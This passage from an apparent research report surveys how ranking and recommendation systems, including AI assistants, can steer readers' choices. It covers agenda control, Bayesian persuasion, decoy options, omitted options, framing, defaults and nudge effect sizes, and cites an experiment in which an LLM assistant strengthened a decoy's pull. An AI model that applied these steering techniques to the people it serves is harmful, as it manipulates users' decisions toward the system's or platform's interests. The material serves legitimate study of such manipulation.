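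The system therefore gets the option x with the highest system value s(x) among those the user would accept over the fallback, meaning those whose user value u(x) is at least the fallback's. The council is 100 percentage points more likely to choose the basin from the one-plan list than from the full list, and it makes no mistake with either.

A system can get round a minimum list length by adding bad plans, as with plans A and C earlier, so such a rule helps only when there are too few bad plans to fill the list. Here only dredging is worse for the council than the basin, so if the list must have at least three plans, the system has to add one that the council prefers to the basin. It would show the pumping station, the basin and dredging, and the council would get 7. But with 1,000 plans on file and ten on the screen, the system can find nine worse plans to show alongside any plan except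 the council's nine least favourite.

A better fallback protects the council more reliably. If the old defences were worth 5.5, the council would refuse the basin, and the system's best remaining option would be the pumping station. Raising the value of the old defences by 1.5 would leave the council better off by 2, even though it wouldn't choose them. A second ranking system with a different owner could serve the same purpose, since the council could turn to it when the first list looked poor.

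### Committees and the order of votes

A council is a group, and majority votes give whoever arranges them a further kind of power. Suppose three councillors rank three plans as follows:

- Councillor A prefers the embankment, then the pumping station, then the buyout.
- Councillor B prefers the pumping station, then the buyout, then the embankment.
- Councillor C prefers the buyout, then the embankment, then the pumping station.

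Councillors A and C prefer the embankment to the pumping station, A and B prefer the pumping station to the buyout, and B and C prefer the buyout to the embankment. Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Opponent in the second vote | Final choice |
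|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping station or buyout | Pumping station | Embankment | Embankment |
| Embankment or pumping station | Embankment | Buyout | Buyout |
| Embankment or buyout | Buyout | Pumping station | Pumping station |

If the councillors vote in each round for the plan they like better, the plan that enters last always wins. But they might look ahead. If the buyout enters last, councillor A can see that it would beat the embankment. A likes the buyout least, so A votes for the pumping station in the first round, and the pumping station then beats the buyout. When councillors look ahead, the system needs a different order to make a given plan win, but it can still make any of the three win.

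This opportunity doesn't always exist. Three people's random, independent rankings of three plans would form a circle only one time in 18. Circles also can't arise when an odd number of voters judge the plans on a single scale, such as cost, and each likes a plan less the further it lies from their own ideal. In that case, the ideal of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, beats every alternative.

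The situation is very different with two scales. Suppose the councillors must decide how many millions to spend on embankments and how many on pumps. Councillor A wants to spend 2 on embankments and 2 on pumps, B wants 10 and 2, and C wants 6 and 8. Each votes for the budget closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. The system starts from a budget of 6 and 4 and proposes three changes in turn.

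| Budget (embankments, pumps) | Distance from A's ideal | Distance from B's ideal | Distance from C's ideal | Supporters of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | – |
| 6, 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | A and B |
| 1, 5 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 | A and C |
| 10, 11 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | B and C |

Each change wins by two votes to one. After three votes, spending has risen from 10 million to 21 million. All three councillors are now further from their ideal budgets than when they began, and would vote to return to the first budget if given the chance.

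Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) that a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, however remote. His theorem applies when proposals vary in at least two dimensions, each voter prefers proposals closer to their own ideal, and every proposal would lose a majority vote to some other. To use the theorem, an agenda setter must know the voters' ideals, make every proposal and decide when the voting stops. The voters must also decide each vote without anticipating later ones. A rule that lets any member propose an amendment removes the setter's monopoly on proposals.

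Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a more limited power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, the setter proposes a single budget, and the voters either accept it or get a known fallback budget. The setter knows the voters' preferences and wants as much spending as possible. Each voter has one ideal budget, and the median voter's choice decides the vote. If that voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, they will accept any budget that is no further from their ideal m than the fallback q. The setter can therefore get a budget of 2m − q when q is below m.

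If the median voter wants to spend 6 million and the fallback is 4 million, the setter gets 8 million. If the fallback is no spending at all, the setter gets 12 million, twice what the median voter wants. If the fallback is already 6 million, the setter gains nothing. The setter therefore benefits from a fallback that voters strongly dislike. This is the same rule as in the five flood plans, with the median voter as the reader.

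### When the system doesn't know what the reader wants

The models so far assume that the system knows everyone's preferences. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) drops that assumption. It models an AI assistant that narrows a search by asking questions, such as whether the user wants a casual dinner or fine dining. The assistant knows what each item is worth to the platform that runs the assistant, but at first neither the platform nor the user knows what each item is worth to the user.

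Each question splits the remaining items into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The next question splits that group, and this continues until one item is left. The user looks only one step ahead. In the basic version, the platform can't hide any items, because the groups in the first question must cover all of them.

This already limits the platform, because the average value of the user's group can never fall from one round to the next. However a group is split, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's. The user therefore always ends up with an item worth at least the average of the full set. The five flood plans have an average value to the council of 6, so the system cannot get the council to choose the storage basin. Of the plans worth 6 or more, the system prefers the pumping station, and it can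 secure that choice with one question: "Do you want the pumping station, or something else?" The pumping station is worth 7 and the other four plans average 5.75, so the council says yes, even though one of those four, the embankment, is worth 9.

To ask that question, the system had to know the council's values. Without that knowledge, any fixed series of questions can fail badly. Suppose there are five plans, numbered from most to least valuable to the system, and the system always offers plan 1 first. One user values plan 5 at 1, plan 2 at 0.25 and the rest at 0. The average is 0.25, so the user would have accepted plan 2 if the system had offered it first (ties go to the system). But once the user turns down plan 1, the average of the remaining four rises to about 0.31, and the user would now reject plan 2 as well. The user ends up with plan 5, which may be worth almost nothing to the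 system. Banchio and colleagues prove that every fixed strategy has this weakness when the least valuable item is worth very little to the system.

By choosing its offers at random, the platform can guarantee itself, on average, a share of what it could have earned by knowing the user's values. If three items are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the platform, its best strategy is to offer the first with probability 0.53 and the second with probability 0.47, and then continue in the same way if the user declines. It can then expect at least 58% of what it could have earned, whatever the user's values are. With n items the guaranteed share is at least 1/(n − 1), but it can be barely more than that, or as low as 11% for ten items and 0.1% for 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and a platform with even a rough idea of what its users like could do much better.

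The results change again if the platform can hide items. If users take the offers at face value and have no alternative, the platform shows only its own favourite. If users have an alternative whose value the platform doesn't know, it never gains by hiding anything, because any hidden item might have kept someone from leaving. It also gains nothing from hiding items when users can see the average value of the hidden set and will leave if that average is higher than the value of every item shown. In the flood example, showing only the storage basin was safe for the system only because it knew exactly how little the old defences were worth.

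In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed strategy to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for demands for algorithmic transparency. But in the model, the fragility hurts the platform. When the platform's interests conflict with the user's, a regulator might welcome a predictable order because it weakens the platform's guaranteed control over the result. The argument against predictability is stronger when the platform pursues a goal the public would endorse. The paper allows for such goals, giving safety and a balanced range of sources as examples.

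### Persuading with true statements

A reader often depends on the system to learn what the options are worth. The system can then influence the choice by choosing which evidence to gather, even if it reports all of that evidence honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she concludes that the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always uncovers the truth.

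The prosecutor does best with an investigation that has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant. For an innocent one it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" result. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of guilt after that result:

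0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

No truthful investigation could raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. Averaged over all possible results, the judge's belief in guilt must equal the 0.3 she started with. If she convicts with probability c, and only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

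The evidence doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. She correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would also be right in 70 if she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The prosecutor gains because the judge acquits by default and a little evidence either way wouldn't change her mind. Results that point to innocence therefore don't hurt the prosecutor, and results that point to guilt can be just strong enough to change the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that these two conditions are generally enough for the party with the evidence, whom they call the sender, to gain. If the prosecutor's payoff instead rose in proportion to the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt, the gains and losses would cancel out, and no investigation would help.

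A plan either appears on a ranked list or doesn't, so the list gives a signal with two values. Suppose 1,000 councils each ask whether one local plan makes the list. Three in ten of these plans would work, and a council builds if the chance of success is at least even. A system whose goal is to get plans built can list all 300 good plans and 300 of the 700 bad ones. Half of the listed plans would work, so all 600 councils that are truthfully told their plan is on the list will build.

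The result depends on the strong assumption that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in full view of the judge and can't alter or suppress what it finds. If he could see the truth first and then say whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore him. If he can withhold results but can't fake them, the outcome is still the same as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran, because she can treat silence as a sign that the results hurt his case. For other forms of communication, the model gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain.

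Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where an organisation follows a fixed rule, as a school does with its grading policy. A ranking system can meet part of the requirement, because its code can apply the same rule to every case. But the councils would also have to know the rule, and few people who read a ranked list know how the system compiled it.

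### Persuasion with a limited number of signals

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies senders who can use only a limited number of different messages, such as a rating agency with a fixed set of grades or a shop with a few "top pick" badges. It notes that two messages are enough for the best possible persuasion when the reader has only two actions to choose from. If ten different reports would all lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can replace them with a single report and get the same convictions. Two messages are also enough when only two states of the world are possible. For decisions of these kinds, limiting a system's output to yes or no does not reduce its power to persuade.

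A cap starts to matter when there are more actions and more possible states. Suppose exactly one of four sites for a flood gate stands on solid rock, and the chances for the four sites are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The council builds at a site only if it is at least 80% sure of the rock there. The system's goal is to get the council to build at any of the four sites.

If the system has two labels, its best plan is to use one to point to site 1, giving it whenever site 1 has the rock and in one sixth of the other cases. That label then appears half the time and is right 80% of the time, so the council builds half the time. With three labels, the system can name the correct site whenever the rock is at site 1, 2 or 3. When the rock is at site 4, it names one of the other three, choosing each in proportion to its initial chance of having the rock. Every label is then right 90% of the time, and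 the council always builds.

The third label doubles the system's success and also helps the council. If building just breaks even at 80%, a system with two labels leaves the council no better off than never building. With three labels the council gains something, and with four it could learn the right site every time. Restricting the messages can therefore hurt the reader as well as reduce the system's success.

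Aybas and Turkel prove a limit on how much one more message can raise the sender's payoff. If the sender's worst possible payoff is zero, going from k messages to k + 1 adds at most 2/(k − 1) of the current payoff. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, and an eleventh can add at most about 22%. The proof takes the best scheme with k + 1 messages and merges two of them into one, leaving the other k − 1 unchanged. Averaged over all possible pairs, the merged schemes give the sender at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the original payoff, so the best scheme with k messages must give at least that much.

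The model also predicts that a sender with too few messages will stretch a favourable label until the reader is barely willing to act on it. Aybas and Turkel see signs of this in a study of 916 collateralized debt obligations (securities backed by pools of loans). A credit rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5% of the average deal, although its internal model supported only 63.4%. This fits the prediction, but an agency that simply wanted to please its clients would also be generous with AAA grades, and many investors probably didn't know how generous it was.

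Finding the best scheme can be hard. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that when the number of signals is capped, it is NP-hard to find a scheme that guarantees even a fixed fraction of the sender's best payoff. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, and a system could still find good schemes for ordinary ones, including by trial and error.

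### Readers who take the list at face value

The 60% limit on convictions holds only because the judge knows how the investigation works. If she took every "guilty" result as an honest finding, the prosecutor could arrange one for every defendant and win every case. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform whose users make a similar mistake. They reason correctly about the products they see, but don't realise how much information the platform had when it chose those products.

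The platform has n products and offers one at a time, at a price. Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0. Users who buy a bad product eventually get bad news about it, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive surface or a drawback that appears late delays the bad news. A mobile game with beautiful graphics and easy early wins is one example, and an embankment that looks sound until the first severe flood would be another.

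Users know that glossy products exist but can't tell which they are. As long as no bad news arrives, they grow more confident in what they have bought. Suppose half the products are bad, and a fifth of the bad ones are glossy and never produce bad news. A user starts out 50% confident that a product is good. After a long time without bad news, the product is almost certainly either good or glossy, so the user's confidence approaches 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. That confidence is correct for a product picked at random, but if the platform deliberately picked a glossy one, the probability that it is good is zero.

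In the model, the platform charges what the user believes the product is worth, so the price climbs from 0.50 towards 0.83 even though the product is worthless. A platform that knows no more than its users offers the product they think best and moves to the next when bad news arrives. A platform with data on many similar users can tell in advance which products are glossy. It may then offer a glossy product instead of one the user rates more highly, because the user's confidence in the glossy one will keep rising.

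Whether this knowledge hurts users depends on how long the gloss lasts. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if it fades quickly, both the platform and users gain. Bad news would soon end sales of a glossy product, so the platform uses its knowledge to steer users away from such products. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform still gains, but users lose more than the platform gains.

A larger range of products then makes things worse, provided that the gloss lasts a long time, the range is already large enough, and users think all the products are about equally promising. If the gloss never fades, the platform needs only one glossy product to keep selling something worthless. If each product has a 10% chance of being glossy, a platform with five products has at least one glossy product 41% of the time, and a platform with 20 has at least one 88% of the time. A longer catalogue helps this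 platform because it knows what will appeal to users. The platform that Banchio and colleagues describe doesn't know its users, and it gets a weaker guarantee as the number of items grows.

The harm depends on users not asking why the platform chose a particular product for them. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues consider users who do ask. Such users might treat any offer other than the product they already rate highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its extra knowledge at all, even to steer users away from bad products. The paper leaves open whether manipulation would last once people are used to platforms that know so much about them.

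## Laboratory experiments on which options are shown and how they are described

In most of these models, readers are rational, so a bad plan can take up a place on a list but can't make another plan on the list more popular. Choice researchers call this property regularity. Adding options to a list should never increase the share of people who choose an option already on it. In symbols, Pr(x; short) ≥ Pr(x; long), where x is any option on the short list and the long list contains everything on the short one. Experiments test whether this holds for real people, whether they notice what a list leaves out, and whether equivalent descriptions lead them to the same choices.

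### Adding an option that nobody should want

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets. Two numbers described each option. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
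| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than another, the target, and is added to make the target look better. This decoy costs as much as the target and has a lower rating, so nobody has a reason to prefer it to the target. It is cheaper than the competitor, so the competitor doesn't beat it on both price and rating.

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each increase violated regularity. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so the individual figures are rough. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later from lists without decoys. The target received 56% of their choices with the decoy and 53% without it. The difference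 may have been small because many students repeated their earlier answers.

Decoys with the target's price but a lower quality rating added 13 points to the target's share, while a decoy with the target's quality but a higher price, $2.20, added only four. Huber and colleagues concluded that the range of quality on the list couldn't alone explain the result. Adding a beer rated 40 stretches that range from 20 points to 30, which could make the competitor's 20-point lead look less impressive. But a beer rated 30 stretches the range further, and it helped the target no more than the beer rated 40.

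### Making an option the middle one

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best justify. A decoy supplies a reason for choosing the target, because the target is plainly better than the decoy. Being the middle option could supply another. An option might therefore gain from a neighbour that is more extreme but not worse, a pattern called the compromise effect.

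Simonson tested how the options shown affect people's choices, using 372 students at three American universities. In one test, every student could choose a $350 or a $299 television, and the third television on the list was either expensive or cheap.

| Television | Picture quality | Share when the list included the $503 set | Share when the list included the $146 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $503 | 100 | 26% | – |
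| $350 | 85 | 51% | 43% |
| $299 | 80 | 23% | 48% |
| $146 | 65 | – | 9% |

(The shares for the $503 and $146 sets are what remains after subtracting the two that Simonson reports.) The $350 set beat the $299 set by 28 points when the $503 set was on the list, and lost to it by five when the $146 set was there instead. One might have expected the $503 set to hurt the $350 set more than the $299 set, taking most of its buyers from the set closer to it in price and quality.

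A third option can affect the choice even when it is unavailable. In Simonson's experiment, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. Of the students whose list also included an out-of-stock 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, 66% took the 12-hour battery. Of those whose list instead included an out-of-stock 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corrosion, 40% did. By the measure used earlier, this is 26 points of steering by unavailable options. A list of flood plans could steer choices in the same way by including a huge sea wall marked "over budget".

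Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share averaged 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

Simonson also told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. The decoy effect was larger among students who expected to be evaluated. Of these students, 87% chose a $2.80 beer that dominated a decoy, compared with 67% of the confidential group. The compromise effect was about the same in both groups. A town council votes in public and has to defend its decision to residents, so decoys may influence it more than they influence a person shopping alone.

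### Decoys that people can see, taste or read about

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that decoys work mainly when numbers describe the options. They ran 19 experiments in which people perceived at least one attribute directly or read about it in words. Some participants tasted fruit drinks, and others looked at photographs of hotel rooms or apartment views. None of the decoys significantly raised the target's share, and a few seemed to lower it. When people could also taste a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

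The researchers then kept the options the same and changed only the format. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the list gave the chances as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When shaded wheels showed the chances, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

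The result was similar with televisions. A decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a rating described the picture quality, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when a photograph showed the quality. In a much larger repeat with 4,033 web users, the decoy neither helped nor hurt the target when people saw photographs. When they saw ratings, the decoy helped only after the researchers adjusted for people who seemed to be clicking at random. Before that adjustment, the target's share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it.

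Across all their experiments, including attempts to replicate other people's results, Frederick and colleagues found a decoy effect in four of five cases where only numbers described the options. They found it in two of five cases where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, and in none of 27 where people had to judge at least one attribute without a number. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times with 23 kinds of product and got 11 reliable effects. When the options had pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found no more effects than chance would produce.

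The best-known decoy also failed to replicate. It is the print-only option in a magazine subscription offered online only for $59, in print only for $125, or in print plus online for $125. In an experiment on 59 business students that Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan published in 2004, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the combined offer from 43% to 72%. Frederick and colleagues tested the same offers on picnickers in Boston, where the combined offer's share went from 26% to 23%, and on about 2,000 web users, where it went from 25% to 21%. Among the web users, 18% chose the print-only subscription even though the combined offer had the same price. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and others may have found print-only appealing.

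Huber and his co-authors replied in 2014 that the effect requires people to be nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, and to see easily that the target beats the decoy. That is a reasonable defence of the psychology, but it implies that a decoy will do little to sway a council that already has a clear favourite.

Reviews of the whole literature are somewhat more favorable to the effect. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, examined 460 tests of 15 effects of this kind from more than 40 years of marketing journals. Most of the tests were unrealistic, mainly because participants' choices had no real consequences for them, but Lang found that the decoy and compromise effects had the best support of the 15. Simonson also mentions two projects that found decoy effects in gambles that participants went on to play for real money.

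The disagreement depends partly on which share of choices is measured. The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers and distinguished an option's absolute share from its share relative to one rival. Suppose 40 people choose the target and 60 choose the competitor, and adding a decoy then draws five people away from the competitor. The target still has 40 buyers, but its share relative to the competitor rises from 40% to about 42%. The meta-analysis found robust effects on relative shares and much weaker ones on absolute shares. The absolute share is the relevant measure for a system trying to get a particular plan built.

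Most ranking systems show scores, prices and percentages, and decoys work best in this format. Their effect may also depend on the units. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, ran two online experiments with 954 adults. They found robust decoy and compromise effects when the attributes had different units that people couldn't compare directly, but a different pattern when the attributes were comparable. So a system that converts cost and protection into marks out of ten may weaken decoys, although the conversion introduces the problem of weights described earlier. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, summarize the evidence by calling such effects robust and ubiquitous but also fragile, because they can disappear or reverse when conditions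 change.

### A decoy with and without AI advice

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, reused the magazine offers to test whether AI advice would protect people from decoys. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Half saw the decoy and half didn't. BIT also randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult the assistant, but BIT had instructed it to ask questions that would make people reflect rather than give them answers.

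In the group without AI, the decoy didn't raise the share choosing the combined offer, which agrees with the failed replications. It did draw people away from the cheap online offer, though. Regression results in the report give these approximate shares for the cheap offer:

| Group | Without decoy | With decoy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| AI available by clicking | 83% | 65% | 18 |
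| Had to consult the AI | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Had to consult an AI that asked questions | 81% | 64% | 17 |

The combined offer gained nothing in the group without AI, so the people who left the cheap offer there must have chosen the decoy, which is ordinary competition from a third option. The striking result is that the cheap offer's share fell much more among people who had to consult the AI.

BIT tested the assistant to look for a cause. When there were only two offers, the assistant sometimes described the expensive one as a trick to influence the buyer, which pushed people towards the cheaper one. When the decoy was included, the assistant could correctly explain that it pushes people towards the combined offer, but then call the combined offer the most logical choice because it was clearly better than the decoy, which is the reasoning the decoy relies on. This fits Simonson's idea that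 a decoy works by giving people a reason for their choice, since language models are good at putting reasons into words.

The same assistant reduced other biases. For example, people who had already paid for a hotel meeting room often kept it when a better room became available for free. Raising the non-refundable payment from $30 to $300 increased the share who kept the hotel room by 29 percentage points without AI, but by only 16 points among people who had to consult the assistant. AI advice therefore doesn't simply make people more or less rational. BIT then took the assistant away and asked everyone to choose a gym membership. People who had seen the first decoy had a similar one on this list. The size of the decoy effect didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

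Uneven dropout seriously weakens the comparison between groups, because consulting the AI took time and many people gave up. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the assistant and 65% of those who got the reflective version. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse if the people who left would have made the choices that most weakened the results. The choices were also hypothetical.

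### What people make of a list with things missing

A decoy works by adding an option to a list, but a system that shows ten flood plans out of 1,000 influences the council mostly by leaving plans out. The council could protect itself by keeping the missing plans in mind. Rational readers in the persuasion models do this, and treat missing information as a sign of bad news.

*Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested how well people allow for omissions. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Another group saw a tree without three of the named branches. This group should have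 added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems".

People who saw the full tree assigned "all other problems" a probability of about 8%. Based on the probabilities they gave the three branches, people who saw the tree without those branches should have assigned it about 47%, but they assigned it about 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but even they moved less than half of the missing probability to "all other problems". So people can fail to count a cause they know about when the diagram leaves it out.

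In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested that people start by giving every category on the list an equal chance, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. Their estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities were divided into categories, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

A simplified version of the idea puts half the weight on the equal split and half on the person's own belief. If a councillor believes that an overflowing river causes 40% of local floods and bad drains cause the other 60%, a list with just those two causes gives the river

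0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 40% = 45%.

If the list instead divides bad drains into blocked drains, narrow drains and broken valves, the river is one of four causes and gets

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 40% = 32.5%.

The second list contains no new facts about the river, but the councillor now thinks the river matters less and may be less interested in an embankment.

In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this pattern for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing such lists. Readers could reasonably treat a short list as evidence, because an honest author would name the important causes and leave the trivial ones under "other". Fox and Clemen argued that such explanations couldn't account for all their results, and the assumption doesn't help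 readers when a system has chosen the categories to influence their judgment.

These experiments asked people to estimate probabilities, not to choose among plans, so they don't show how many councils would ask to see an eleventh plan. They do suggest that a line saying "990 other plans not shown" would be a weak protection, because the full fault tree and the short one both had a branch for everything else, and people still gave that branch far too little weight.

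### Describing one outcome in two ways

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard experiment on framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of deaths instead of the number of people saved.

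| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 28% |
| "400 people will die" | 22% | 78% |

The change of wording moved 50% of the choices. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses.

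In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues found the same effect when they asked 238 patients, 424 radiologists and 491 business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Some participants read the figures as chances of living and others as chances of dying. When the description named the treatments, 18% of those who read chances of living chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read chances of dying. The wording affected the radiologists at least as much as the patients.

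Framing has a much better replication record than decoys. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was clearly present but about half its original size, with a standardised difference of 0.60 compared with 1.13 originally. If choices split evenly across the two descriptions combined, a difference of 0.60 would correspond to about 37% of people choosing a programme under one description and 63% under the other.

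It is less clear whether this makes people irrational. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can convey information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about its past. A doctor who mentions the survival rate may be hinting that the treatment is good. If so, patients who respond to the wording are using real information about what the doctor thinks.

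In 2014, David Mandel also questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. The framing effect disappeared in his experiments when he added the word "exactly". Valerie Reyna and colleagues later found that the effect persisted despite such clarifications, so the question is still open.

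The leakage argument makes framing look more reasonable between people, but it doesn't make a ranking system safer. When a person writes "ninety of 100 houses stay dry", a reader can sensibly take the wording as a hint that the engineers approve of the plan. If a system tried both wordings and kept the one that got more plans adopted, its choice reflects no such judgement, and the reader can infer only that this wording was more persuasive.

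### Pre-selected options

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 experiments with 73,675 participants and found an average standardised effect of 0.68, roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing an option. Results varied widely. In several experiments the default had no significant effect, and in two it made people less likely to choose the option.

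People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they feel they already own it, or because they read it as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

A plain ranked list has no default, because if the council doesn't choose, nothing gets built. A designer can easily add one by ticking the box next to the first plan or putting a button marked "continue" under it. The system would still show and rank every option and leave the decision to a person, but the display would now include a default, one of the strongest influences on choice that experimenters have found. Even without the tick, readers may take first place as a recommendation, which is one possible source of the position effects covered in the next section.

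### How large the average effect is

*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over 450 measured effects and more than two million participants. The average standardised effect was 0.43, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from about 40% to 60%. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as setting a default, had larger effects than changes to the information people read.

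The studies showed signs of publication bias, which inflates such averages. In an experiment with 50 people in each of two groups, chance alone will often produce a difference of ten points, so a difference must reach about 20 points to count as significant. If the real effect is five points and journals print only significant results, every published effect will be about four times too large or more.

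Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later that year with a method that averages over several models of how results go missing. They estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would move an even split by less than two percentage points. Their title, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, is stronger than the analysis supports. Effects also differed a good deal between studies, so some nudges could work well even if the average one hardly works. The average combines defaults, reminder letters and food labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

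For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of every trial, published or not, run by two large American organisations that test nudges for governments. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. The researchers attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

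The 1.4-point figure is probably the best available estimate of the effect of a typical wording change in a letter or email that a government sends to everyone. It is less informative about ranked lists, because the government trials hardly ever changed a default or removed an option. The trials also mostly tried to get people to do something, such as pay a bill or attend an appointment, and it may be easier to move someone from one flood plan to another if they are going to choose a plan anyway.

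### What an average leaves out when the display can vary by person

These averages measure the effect of showing everyone the same display, but a ranking system can show each reader a different one. A display with an average effect of zero may still have large effects in opposite directions on different readers.

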